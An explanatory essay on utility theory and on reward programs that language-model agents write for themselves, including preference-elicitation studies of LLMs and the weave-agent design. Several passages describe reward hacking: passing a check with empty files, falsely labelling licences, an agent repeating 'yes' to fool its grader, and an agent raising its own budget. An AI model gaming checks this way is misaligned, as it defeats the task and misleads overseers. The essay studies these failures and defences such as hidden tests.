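# Reward functions written by language models, and how an agent's preferences are represented

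## Utility functions, reward functions and reward programs

A reward program is a short piece of code that reads the state or history of an environment and returns a score. People have written reward programs by hand for decades, mostly to train software that plays games or controls robots. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write them too. This makes it possible to build an agent that writes several reward programs for its current task, chooses one, and plans its actions to score well on it, rather than relying on one permanent measure of what is good.

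Economists and decision theorists usually describe a rational agent as having a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, uses a similar idea called a reward function. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which does little harm in conversation but causes a lot of confusion in arguments about a machine's preferences.

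### Preferences over lotteries

An agent that can rank every outcome from worst to best can choose between actions whose outcomes are certain, but most actions can turn out in more than one way. *Values*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, gives a minimal example in which going left leaves the world as it is, while going right leads to something either better or worse. The agent cannot tell whether the risk is worth taking from the ranking alone, because it also needs to know how much better and how much worse those outcomes are.

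John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to get that information in the 1940s. They considered preferences over lotteries as well as over outcomes, where a lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. They then laid down four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
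- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of C into both.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that prize.

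The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller choosing a holiday, who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam when the chance of Cardiff is exactly three in four. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. The traveller's preferences therefore determine a utility function only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, so a utility of 4 has no meaning on its own.

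This result means only that an agent whose preferences obey the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. It doesn't tell us how the agent produces those preferences, and the agent's code or memory might not contain a utility function. *Values* therefore treats the utility function as an idealisation and expects most agents to hold their values in some other form. A large part of the dispute about reward programs is over what that form might be, and whether it matters that a utility function could describe the resulting preferences.

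### Reward, return and planning

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the state is assumed to contain everything that bears on the next reward and the next state, so knowing the earlier past would not improve the prediction (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*). For an agent with a budget, the state therefore has to include the money spent so far. Otherwise, two situations that look identical could differ in whether the next purchase breaks the budget.

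A reward function gives a number to each step of experience, and the agent seeks a high total. The total is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Every step counts equally if γ = 1, while at γ = 0.9 a reward loses a tenth of its remaining value with each step of delay. Because most tasks involve chance, the agent maximises the expected value of G.

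An agent can use a reward function to choose actions in two common ways. It can learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. As the agent acts and collects rewards, a training procedure adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The agent can also use a planner, which searches over possible action sequences for one that scores well. A planner needs a way to predict the effects of its actions, but it can switch to a new reward function immediately, while a policy would need more training. Many systems combine the two, with a policy that proposes actions and a planner that compares them.

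A reward function and a utility function over outcomes can assign different values to the same events. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 when it finishes a job and 0 before that. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its return is about 0.39 if it finishes at step 10 and about 0.14 if it finishes at step 20. A utility function that depends only on whether the job is finished gives both cases the same value. The preference for speed comes from the discount factor, which the designer may have chosen only to make training run smoothly.

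Utility functions and reward functions can be translated into each other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from a utility function over whole histories and gives the agent a reward at each step equal to the change in the utility of the history so far. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the final history minus the utility at the start. However, such a reward may depend on everything that has happened, which a limited agent may be unable to remember. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can represent fewer preferences. Bowling and colleagues proved that those preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom in addition to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four.

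### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, it continues the text one word or part of a word at a time, in English or Python, for example. By itself, it cannot open a file or spend money.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a language-model agent as a language model together with a "harness" and a "scaffold", software that gives the model access to tools and runs it in a loop. In one turn of the loop, the program might list the contents of a project folder and paste the list into the model's prompt. The model then writes code to download an archive of old drawings. The program runs the code, pastes the output or error message below it, and prompts the model again, so the model can see whether the download worked and try something else if it didn't.

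The surrounding program can prompt the language model to write a function that scores the state of the folder, as well as code for actions. That function is a reward program, and the language model, together with its prompt and context, is its generator.

### A reward program for a small job

Consider an agent that must assemble a royalty-free dataset for under $1,000. The job is a variation on one that John David Pressman, writing as JD-P, in *Weave Agent Specification* (2024), set out for an experimental system called the weave-agent. A reward program for it could look like this:

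```python
import json

ROYALTY_FREE = {"CC0", "CC BY", "public domain"}

def reward(state) -> float:
    try:
        train = json.loads(state.files["train.json"])
        val = json.loads(state.files["val.json"])
    except (KeyError, json.JSONDecodeError):
        return 0.0
    licensed = all(row.get("licence") in ROYALTY_FREE for row in train + val)
    return float(licensed and state.spent < 1000)
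```

The program looks for two files, one with examples for training a model and one with examples for validating it. If either file is missing or is not valid JSON (a common text format for data), the score is 0. Otherwise the program reads the licence in every row and compares the money spent with the limit. The score is 1 if everything is in order and 0 otherwise.

This is a sparse reward, meaning one that comes rarely. Here the agent gets it only when the whole job is done, and until then it has no sign of whether it is getting closer. A version that gave a quarter of a point for each check would be dense, with reward at many steps. Dense rewards are easier to learn from, but they also assign values to half-finished work, and someone has to get those values right.

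JD-P's original was a list of nine yes-or-no questions, written in English rather than code, for a language model to answer. One asks whether the source of the material respects copyright law. A language model can at least attempt that question, whereas the Python version reads a label and assumes it is correct. However, "yes" is the desired answer to only eight of the questions. The other asks whether the method would exceed the $1,000 budget, so software that counted every "yes" as a success would reward overspending.

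The simplest alternative to a program is a lookup table that lists a number for each outcome. A table is enough for the three holidays but unworkable for the dataset. If the files hold 1,000 drawings and each could be any of a million, the number of possible datasets is a one followed by 6,000 zeros, even before considering licences or cost. The program handles all of them in a dozen lines, including datasets its writer never imagined. Pressman draws on this contrast in the essay *varieties of doom*, where he doubts that a real agent's reward programs sit in a fixed table any more than its possible actions do. His remark contains two claims. The first, which nobody disputes, is that a program stores a function far more compactly than a table does. The second, more contentious claim is that the agent should keep writing new programs. This is a separate claim because a program that never changes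 defines a function as fixed as the table's.

The other alternative is a learned reward model, a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a score. Developers train it on data such as pairs of answers that people have compared or recordings of an expert at work. Sapora and colleagues object that nobody can easily check what such networks reward, and that learning a reward from demonstrations often takes a lot of data. In their method, a language model writes the reward in Python, in the same form as the function above. They also observe that a reward is often far simpler to write down than the behaviour that earns it. In the dataset example, checking the files takes a dozen lines of code, while finding the drawings takes much more work. One clear advantage of networks is that they can learn to score whether a drawing looks like a cat, which no one knows how to do in a dozen lines of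 ordinary code.

A readable reward program can still be wrong. In Python, `all` returns true for an empty list, so the program above gives full marks to an agent that creates two files, each containing only a pair of square brackets, without collecting any drawings or spending any money. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Even if the program required 1,000 rows, the agent could copy one drawing 1,000 times or write "CC0" beside material that belongs to somebody else.

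The general pattern is Goodhart's law, that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises it hard. A contractor who delivers two valid, licensed files under budget has nearly always delivered something usable, so the checks measure contractors' work fairly well. A planner that looks for the easiest way to score 1 will choose the exceptions, which pass the checks but aren't usable. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on AI alignment, predicts that such literal-minded failures will return as a serious problem because reward functions are written in code. Using a language model as the judge instead of code does not remove the problem. Pressman describes an agent that learned to write "yes" repeatedly, because the repetition led the model grading it to answer "yes" to any question.

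One defence is to score the agent with a check that it did not write and cannot change, such as a hidden test. A score from such a check is called a verified reward. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* attributes much of current agents' ability to training on verified rewards. An agent that writes its own reward program lacks this protection, at least for the part of the job that the program scores.

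### Three views and four questions

One view is that capable agents have a single fixed utility function, or will acquire one, whatever programs they write. A second view is that an agent does best to generate its preferences as programs when it needs them, and that the utility function that might summarise those preferences explains little about what the agent will do. The third is that an agent should treat each generated program as an uncertain guess about what people want, and correct it as it learns more.

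Their supporters disagree on four questions:

- What can such programs express? Ours covers files, labels and dollars, and leaves out whether anyone would want the drawings.
- Do language models write the reward that someone asked for, or one that merely resembles it, like the program that accepts an empty list?
- What happens when a planner searches against the program, with far more patience for finding holes than its writer had for closing them?
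- If the agent can revise its reward programs, what stops it from raising the budget to $2,000 when the money runs out?

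## The case for a fixed utility function

An agent that rewrites its reward program to raise its budget from $1,000 to $2,000 has some basis for preferring the new program. On the fixed-function view, it judges every program it writes by the same fixed underlying preferences. The view began as a theoretical argument about what goes wrong for agents that lack such preferences. Since 2025, its supporters have also cited measurements of language models' choices.

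### The money pump

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a page from a wiki on mathematics and AI alignment, describes a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a mushroom slice, the diner pays one cent to swap it for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, ending up with the same slice and one cent less.

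Preferences like these can arise unintentionally from combining sensible criteria. Suppose the agent that needs drawings has written three reward programs to compare archives, one each for size, sharpness and labelling. Of any two archives, it prefers the one that scores higher on more of the programs.

| Archive | Size | Sharpness | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Library | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
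| Newspaper | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

The library's archive beats the museum's on sharpness and labelling, the newspaper's beats the library's on size and labelling, and the museum's beats the newspaper's on size and sharpness. Suppose the agent holds the museum's archive and will pay $1 for any improvement. A dealer can swap it for the library's, then the newspaper's, then the museum's again, and collect $3 per round. After 333 rounds, the agent has spent $999 of its $1,000 and holds the archive it started with.

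A utility function makes this cycle impossible. If the newspaper's number is higher than the library's, and the library's is higher than the museum's, the museum's can't be higher than the newspaper's. If the agent had added up the three programs' scores instead of counting wins, each archive would have had one total, and the dealer would have run out of trades that the agent would accept.

The argument also applies to a utility function that changes over time. An agent that prefers the museum's archive every morning and the library's every afternoon will pay for two swaps a day, even though its preferences are consistent at any given moment. An agent that plans far ahead would therefore have a reason to protect its goals from change.

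In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales presents the argument that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility could be offered a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss. On this argument, if highly capable AI systems avoid such losses, we should expect them to behave as if they were maximising expected utility. Bales credits Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, with inspiring the argument. *Why you must maximize expected utility* makes the stronger claim that anyone trying to steer the future in a consistent direction must be an expected-utility maximiser.

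In a passage that Pressman quotes in *varieties of doom*, Yudkowsky also predicts that a machine learning system trained on sensory data will settle into "the convergent shape of expected utility", with a utility function over its model of the environment. The agent would then care about the world as its model represents it, so it would want the drawings to exist, for example, and not just want a file checker to return 1. An agent with cyclic preferences wastes effort even when nobody is exploiting it, like a traveller who keeps flying between three cities because each looks better than the last. On this account, training that rewards results should remove such preferences.

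Yudkowsky's claim differs from the common remark that a language model's utility function is to predict the next word. Several contributors to a discussion titled *Does a LLM have a utility function?* object that the remark confuses a training signal with a goal. Training uses the prediction score to adjust the network, but once the developer freezes the network and releases it, the score no longer affects its behaviour. If the released model has preferences, researchers have to find them in its behaviour or its internal workings.

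### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a utility function in the answers of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two events at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten with the events in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each event. The 500 events form 124,750 possible pairs, but their default sampling rule needs only about 9,000, and an algorithm chose the pairs likely to be most informative.

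A model that picks the kayak 14 times out of 20 doesn't fit a utility function that gives each event a single number, because such a function implies the same choice every time. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a random utility model, which treats the utility of each event as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is the probability that x's draw is higher:

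P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 1, it predicts 76%. A fitting procedure adjusts all the means and standard deviations until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

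The researchers then measured coherence in three ways. Average confidence, a rough test of completeness, is the share of answers that go to the more popular option in each pair. The probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen events tests transitivity. Held-out accuracy is how often the fitted utilities predict the model's choice on pairs not used in the fitting. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on answers generated by coin flips.

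| Measure | Coin flips | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out accuracy | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Log probability of a cycle | −0.484 | −1.61 |

If the logarithms are to base ten, the last row means that about one trio in three forms a cycle for coin flips and one in 40 for GPT-4o. Mazeika and colleagues report that the rate falls below 1% in the largest models. Held-out accuracy has a correlation of 0.76 with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam they used to measure capability.

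Consistent choices between events that are sure to happen don't show that a model maximises expected utility, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries. The researchers therefore also offered the models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared the utility that a model's choices implied for each lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87. This roughly fits Yudkowsky's prediction, since nobody had set out to train the models to rank things as different as kayaks and poverty rates.

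Two results in the same paper fit less well with the idea that a model has a fixed utility function that determines its choices. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, Llama 3.1 8B named its highest-utility option only 36.6% of the time. More capable models did so more often. The researchers also trained the Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A developer can therefore change much of a small model's measured utility function with ordinary training.

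### Order, wording and the missing third option

Critics have focused on how the questions are asked. Some models favor whichever option comes first. To correct for this, Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and pool the answers, so a model that always says "A" is counted as indifferent. Pooling stops the bias from creating a false preference, but it also means that the pooled answers can form a clean ranking even when individual answers flip with the order of the options.

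Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, estimated each model's position bias separately, so they could check how much it affected their results. Across 20 models, the more capable ones had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 on a set of Quora-style questions. After they removed the models with strong position biases, the correlation was −0.60. On a second set, of tasks from real occupations, it weakened to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. Wang and colleagues still prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a model with cyclic choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but if much of the trend on occupational tasks comes from weak models that favour one position, the trend is little evidence about whether strong models are acquiring a utility function.

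Wording can have larger effects. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on two classic moral dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. Responses shifted by 69 to 100 percentage points across the original prompt and three variants, including one that reversed the order. All the versions were meant to measure the same disposition, and the author argues that none should be treated as the one that reveals it. Federal Reserve researchers Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in simple allocation games but tended to keep more of it when the social context was hidden.

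The third complaint is that a choice between "A" and "B" has no option for indifference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), who studied 24 models, argue that a forced choice mixes real preferences with artefacts of the method. Repeated sampling partly addresses this complaint, since an indifferent model should split its answers evenly. A utility function also fits random answers very badly, so noise alone can't explain an accuracy of 92%. But a consistent, trivial habit could explain it, such as always choosing the event that sounds more important.

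Mazeika and colleagues concede that their prompts don't specify the current state of the world, so a model that assumes cancer has already been cured may put little value on the news of a cure. Differences between two models' utilities may therefore reflect their beliefs as well as their preferences. A defender of a fixed utility function could use the same ambiguity to explain the effects of wording, because a new phrasing may change how the model interprets the options. But it is hard to explain a shift of 100 points between versions of one dilemma this way.

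### From rankings to behaviour

The rankings themselves have held up on newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, with separate sets of outcomes for countries, religions, animal species and policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and outcome set, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average and never less than 88.9%. Developers probably did not intend some of these preferences. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same work, the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

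Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They presented writing tasks as competitions and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. One version of the prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two entries without seeing which outcomes had been offered. Over 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

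The models had room to do better, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when the researchers added a sentence urging them to do well. Entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. This second result gives some support to defenders of a fixed utility function, because it shows that a consequence can affect the quality of the work. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained all the models to oppose, so a learned aversion to certain topics would explain the result as well as a utility function would.

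A reader commented on the post that an essay competition is a poor way to put lives at stake. The author agreed that the balance is tricky, because a more explicit prompt would reveal to the models what the experimenter hoped to see. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test run earlier at the UK AI Security Institute. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

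Preferences show up more clearly when a model chooses its own work. Wang and colleagues made each model choose one of two tasks and then do it. Models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words or listing Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The result suggests that measured preferences are more than talk, and it is hard to attribute to training, since developers want models that will do tedious work. But a preference for less tedious work is still far from a utility function over the state of the world.

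The fixed-function view depends most on utilities measured in one setting predicting choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this. The researchers fitted preferences to models' answers in an elicitation task, then used them to predict choices in the final round of several games, where there are no later rounds to plan for. Predictions and choices differed most consistently on how much money the model itself ended up with. In other respects, such as the partner's payoff, the size of the error depended on the game and the model. So far, one function describes a model's answers to one kind of question very well but only partly describes its behaviour elsewhere.

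### What the theorems leave open

These results would not refute the theoretical argument, because it concerns agents more capable than the ones tested. In a comment on *another argument against maximizer centric alignment*, a defender extends this point to current models in general. He writes that the argument applies to any system that could optimise the world on its own as humans can, which is what the leading companies are trying to build. The way current models work would then be little evidence for or against the argument.

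A more basic difficulty is that the utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a description of the agent, and needn't match anything inside it. If any function is allowed, the description is also empty, because every agent perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does and 0 to everything else. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* credits this point to the AI researcher Rohin Shah. The usual answer is that the claim concerns simple functions, so a capable agent's behaviour should be easier to predict from a short statement of what it wants than from a list of its habits. That is a substantive prediction, but the money pump argument doesn't establish it, because an agent can avoid every money pump while pursuing something extremely complicated.

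Defenders can also point to evidence from inside the network. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that read a model's internal activity, to recover the utilities they had fitted to its choices. The probes did little better than chance on small models and nearly matched the fitted utilities on large ones. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so this alone doesn't show that the utilities affect the model's choices. Stronger evidence comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). According to a summary from MATS, a research fellowship programme, a probe trained on a model in its usual role of helpful assistant could also steer its choices, even when the model was playing an evil character with opposite preferences. The model appears to have one internal scale for how good an option is,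 while the character it is playing determines where each option falls on the scale. This is evidence that models store something like utility, but also that its content isn't fixed.

Another gap in the argument concerns completeness. In the example of the three archives, the agent might instead prefer one archive to another only if none of its three programs scores the first lower and at least one scores it higher. It would then have no preference between the museum's archive and the library's, but it wouldn't be indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would take whichever archive came with an extra dollar, whereas this agent still couldn't rank them, because the museum's would still be larger and the library's sharper.

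A dealer can try to exploit the gap. The agent has no reason to refuse to trade the museum's archive for the library's, or to then pay $1 to swap back. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the museum's archive and a dollar less, although its preferences contain no cycle. The agent can avoid this loss, still without a complete ranking, by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the museum's archive for free, it would refuse to buy it back for $1. Robert Aumann worked out a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962, and a contributor to *Does a LLM have a utility function?* cites it as a reminder that not all preferences fit the standard form.

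A defender can reply that the rule fills the gap as the agent goes along. Once the agent has swapped the museum's archive for the library's, it acts as if the library's were at least as good, and an observer could describe everything it does from then on with a complete ranking. That is correct, but the ranking depends on which offer came first, so it can't be the fixed function the agent had from the start. A utility function over whole histories could include the order of the offers, but it would need to be as detailed as the rule, which brings back the worry about empty descriptions.

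The better reply is that gaps in an agent's preferences make it pass up large gains. An agent that waits for all three programs to agree will have no reason to accept an archive that is a thousand times larger and very slightly less sharp. Training for results would favour an agent that makes such trades, and making them consistently requires a rate of exchange between size and sharpness, which is most of what a utility function supplies. This argument supports a tendency, not a guarantee. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that coherence arguments don't show that advanced AI must obey the axioms, but do suggest some pressure in that direction, at least for systems that are somewhat goal-directed to begin with. Even if AI systems did grow to resemble expected-utility maximisers, the cause could be something other than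 this pressure. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* raises the possibility that people drift towards this way of deciding because they came across some simple mathematics and took it as a role model. Language models might pick up the same tendency from what those people wrote.

### Reward programs as instruments

If the fixed-function view is right, a reward program is a tool that the agent writes because checking three conditions takes less computation than working out the full consequences of every action. The agent keeps the program for as long as it serves the agent's real preferences, which belong to the generator. An overseer who reads the program learns what the agent is currently checking for, and one who edits it changes those checks but not the agent's preferences. Pressman objects that a utility function is the wrong level for explaining what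 causes preferences, but he too places those causes in whatever generates the programs.

Researchers could test this view by fitting a model's utilities from forced choices, having the same model write reward programs that score the same outcomes, and comparing the two rankings. If the view is correct, a model that values lives differently by nationality should use the same weights in a program it writes for allocating medical aid, at least where the instructions leave room for them. Mazeika and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman, and Wang and colleagues compared utilities with answers, essays and choices of task, but not with reward code. The essay results are a reason to doubt that the rankings would match, although writing a reward program is closer to stating a preference than writing a good essay is.

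## The case for generating reward programs as they are needed

Pressman agrees with defenders of the fixed-function view that an agent should avoid money pumps, and that it should be slow to change its goals if it plans far ahead. He disagrees with them about what produces the agent's preferences.

### From a ranking to a bin of programs

Pressman's argument starts from the observation that a thing's value depends on the situation. People miss summer in winter and winter in summer. An agent needs some way to compute these changes in value, whether or not classical utility theory can represent them. For the agent that collects drawings, 500 cat drawings are worth a lot when the folder is empty and very little when the folder already holds 5,000. The statistician Leonard Savage allowed for this in a later version of decision theory, which treats an act as a function that gives a consequence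 for each possible state of the world.

A table of such functions would be even larger than the table of possible datasets, so the agent needs programs that can read whatever part of the state turns out to matter. But there are too many possible programs to consider one by one. A program of a dozen lines, each of which could be any of 20 statements, could be written in about four quadrillion ways, nearly all useless. A language model trained on code puts most of its probability on the few programs that suit the situation described in its prompt. Pressman therefore thinks the simplest practical solution is to have the model write a set of reward programs in context, draw one "from the bin" and execute it. He finds it fairly obvious that real agents should work this way.

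He then turns to Yudkowsky's prediction that trained systems will converge on maximizing expected utility. A utility function that covered everything such an agent might do would have to range over every state the agent can represent. The most compact way to store it would be a generative model such as a neural network, which brings the argument back to the generator. Pressman compares the utility function to assembly code, the elementary instructions that a processor carries out. Assembly code describes a program's behaviour completely, but a programmer who wants to know why a spreadsheet rounds a number wrongly is better off reading the source code. Similarly, someone who wants to know why an agent prefers one archive to another should look at what made it write that reward program.

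The weakest step in the argument is from "preferences depend on the state" to "the agent should keep writing new programs", because a single permanent program can also read the state. The better reason for new programs is that their writers can't foresee everything. Whoever wrote Monday's program didn't know that the archive found on Wednesday would keep its licences in a separate file. An agent could also skip the programs and ask the language model to judge each state directly. That would handle surprises at least as well, but a program takes less compute to run thousands of times during planning, gives the same answer each time, and can be read before the agent acts on it.

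A defender of the fixed function can also reply that if nobody retrains the generator, the generator and the rule for drawing programs together define one unchanging function from the agent's history to the probability of each score. Pressman can accept this, since his complaint is that such a function explains little. The two sides still expect different things when the context changes but the outcomes stay the same. The large swings between versions of one moral dilemma fit Pressman's account, in which the wording helps generate the preference. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted could summarize what one generator tends to produce when asked one kind of question. But an account that accommodates both results doesn't predict either of them. To predict them, Pressman would need to identify which features of the generator keep some preferences steady and let others move, and he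 doesn't do this.

### One cycle of the dataset job

Written out as a procedure, the proposal looks like this:

```
while time remains and the job has not passed its final check:
    state    = observe()
    context  = task + history + state
    bin      = N programs sampled from p(r | context)
    bin      = the programs in bin that run on state without an error
    r        = one program drawn from bin
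    plan     = search for actions after which r should return a high score
    expected = the score r should return after the plan's first action
    carry out the plan's first action
    actual   = r(observe())
    if actual < expected:
        repair the plan
    add the action, r and actual to history
```

The expression p(r | context) is the probability that the generator writes program r when given that context. The final check is a test that someone else wrote before the agent started.

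In the original version of the job, the drawings are ASCII art, pictures made out of letters and punctuation marks. JD-P, in *RetroInstruct*, describes the larger project that the name refers to, a royalty-free dataset for training language models to follow instructions. Suppose that the agent has found an archive of 1,200 such drawings with their licences. It has spent nothing, and neither `train.json` nor `val.json` exists yet. The generator writes three programs:

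- Program A returns 1 if both files load as valid JSON.
- Program B counts the rows that have a caption, a royalty-free licence and a drawing that no earlier row contains, then divides by 1,000, up to a maximum score of 1.
- Program C is meant to do the same as B, but it calls a library that isn't installed.

Running the programs on the current state eliminates C. A remains because it runs without error, even though it accepts two empty lists. If the agent then picks between A and B at random, it has an even chance of planning with A. It could instead average their scores, which is closer to the third view.

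Suppose it draws B. The planner considers copying the archive into the two files as it stands, and predicts a score of 0 because the drawings have no captions. It then considers having the language model write a caption for each drawing first, and predicts a score of 1. The agent carries out the second plan and runs B on the files it produced. The score is 0.87, because the archive contains 330 duplicates and only 870 different drawings. The agent therefore adds a search for a second archive to its plan. In the next cycle it may write a program that checks only whether the new archive has at least 130 drawings that the first one lacks.

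The agent needed a new program at that point because nobody knew about the duplicates when the job began. The draw between A and B is the concerning part of the cycle, since nothing in the procedure so far makes the generator more likely to produce programs like B than like A.

### The weave-agent

Pressman had been building an agent along these lines since 2024. In the specification for the weave-agent, Pressman organises the work around a list called an action stack. Each item contains an expectation of what the agent should observe if the step succeeds, an action, and a set of evaluations, which are questions about whether the step did succeed. The last item is the goal, which has no action, only the expectation of a finished dataset and the nine yes-or-no questions.

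Planning starts with an empty stack. The system prompts a language model to predict whether carrying out the stack would make the goal's evaluations pass, and the model predicts that it would not. The model then identifies the problem (there is no starting point) and inserts a step that creates a project directory. This step has its own expectation and its own questions, such as whether listing the parent folder shows the new directory. The system repeats the prediction about the goal, and the model adds steps until it predicts that the whole stack would work. The agent begins to act only after that. After each step, it applies the same questions to the real output, and if an expectation fails, it returns to the planner for repairs.

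Pressman's practical reason for writing the expectations down is that, in his experience, neural networks are better at judging whether two things match than at spotting problems unprompted. That makes "did the thing you expected happen?" an easier question for them than "is anything wrong?".

The answers come from the model's token probabilities. A language model assigns a score, called a logit, to every word or part of a word that could come next. If the logit for "yes" is a and the logit for "no" is b, the probability of "yes" out of the two is:

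P(yes) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

This gives the agent a number between 0 and 1 that it can compare, whereas a written answer would give it only a word. The number also guides a tree search, in which the system generates several continuations of an unfinished text, scores each one with questions of this kind, and continues from the best.

The code that JD-P (2024) published that December implements the design as a loop of "ticks". In each tick the model writes, in order, a discussion of the situation, a Python function that acts, an expectation, and at least one evaluation. An evaluation can be ordinary Python, which the instructions recommend for checks such as whether a file exists, or it can call the yes/no scorer to judge things such as whether a piece of writing flows well. If an action or evaluation crashes, the system pastes the error message into the context and the model tries again, up to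 three attempts in all. The evaluations in ordinary Python are reward programs in the full sense, because they are short and the agent writes them for the situation at hand.

Unlike in the procedure above, the weave-agent runs its action before it writes the evaluation. It still has to write the check without seeing what the action returned, because the result enters its history only later. But a check written after the action can't have helped to choose it. The tree search does help to choose the action, but it optimises the answers to a fixed list of questions about the quality of the text. Within a tick, the planner therefore doesn't search against the generated programs, which can affect behaviour only afterwards, through what the agent reads in its history and through training.

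In a tic-tac-toe game log included with the code, a discussion that suggested an occupied square received a high question score. The agent held the centre of the board, and its opponent had taken the top left corner, square 0. After searching for about 55 seconds, the agent wrote a discussion that recommended taking a corner, "e.g., 0 or 8". The scorer was asked whether the discussion showed high-quality reasoning and ended in a reasonable solution, and it answered "yes" with a probability of 89.832%. The suggestion of square 0 did no harm, because the Python function that the agent wrote next read the board and chose among the free corners. This is a single case, but it is a good argument for using programs that read the state rather than a model's impression of prose.

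People make mistakes in checks too. A person wrote the function for the final check in the same game. Its description requires the agent to have beaten its opponent twice in a row, but the code accepts one win in the last ten games.

A person writes these final checks in a "bootstrap file", which also shows the model an example of a successful first step. *Prompt For Mistral-large To Create A Weave-Agent Bootstrap File* (JD-P, 2025) includes a guide to writing them. The agent can read the file, so a test that contained the answer to a puzzle would give it away. For a task in which the agent has to break a cipher, Pressman stores only a hash of the solution, a fingerprint that is easy to compute from the solution but practically impossible to reverse. The agent writes its answer to a file, and the test compares that answer's hash with the stored one.

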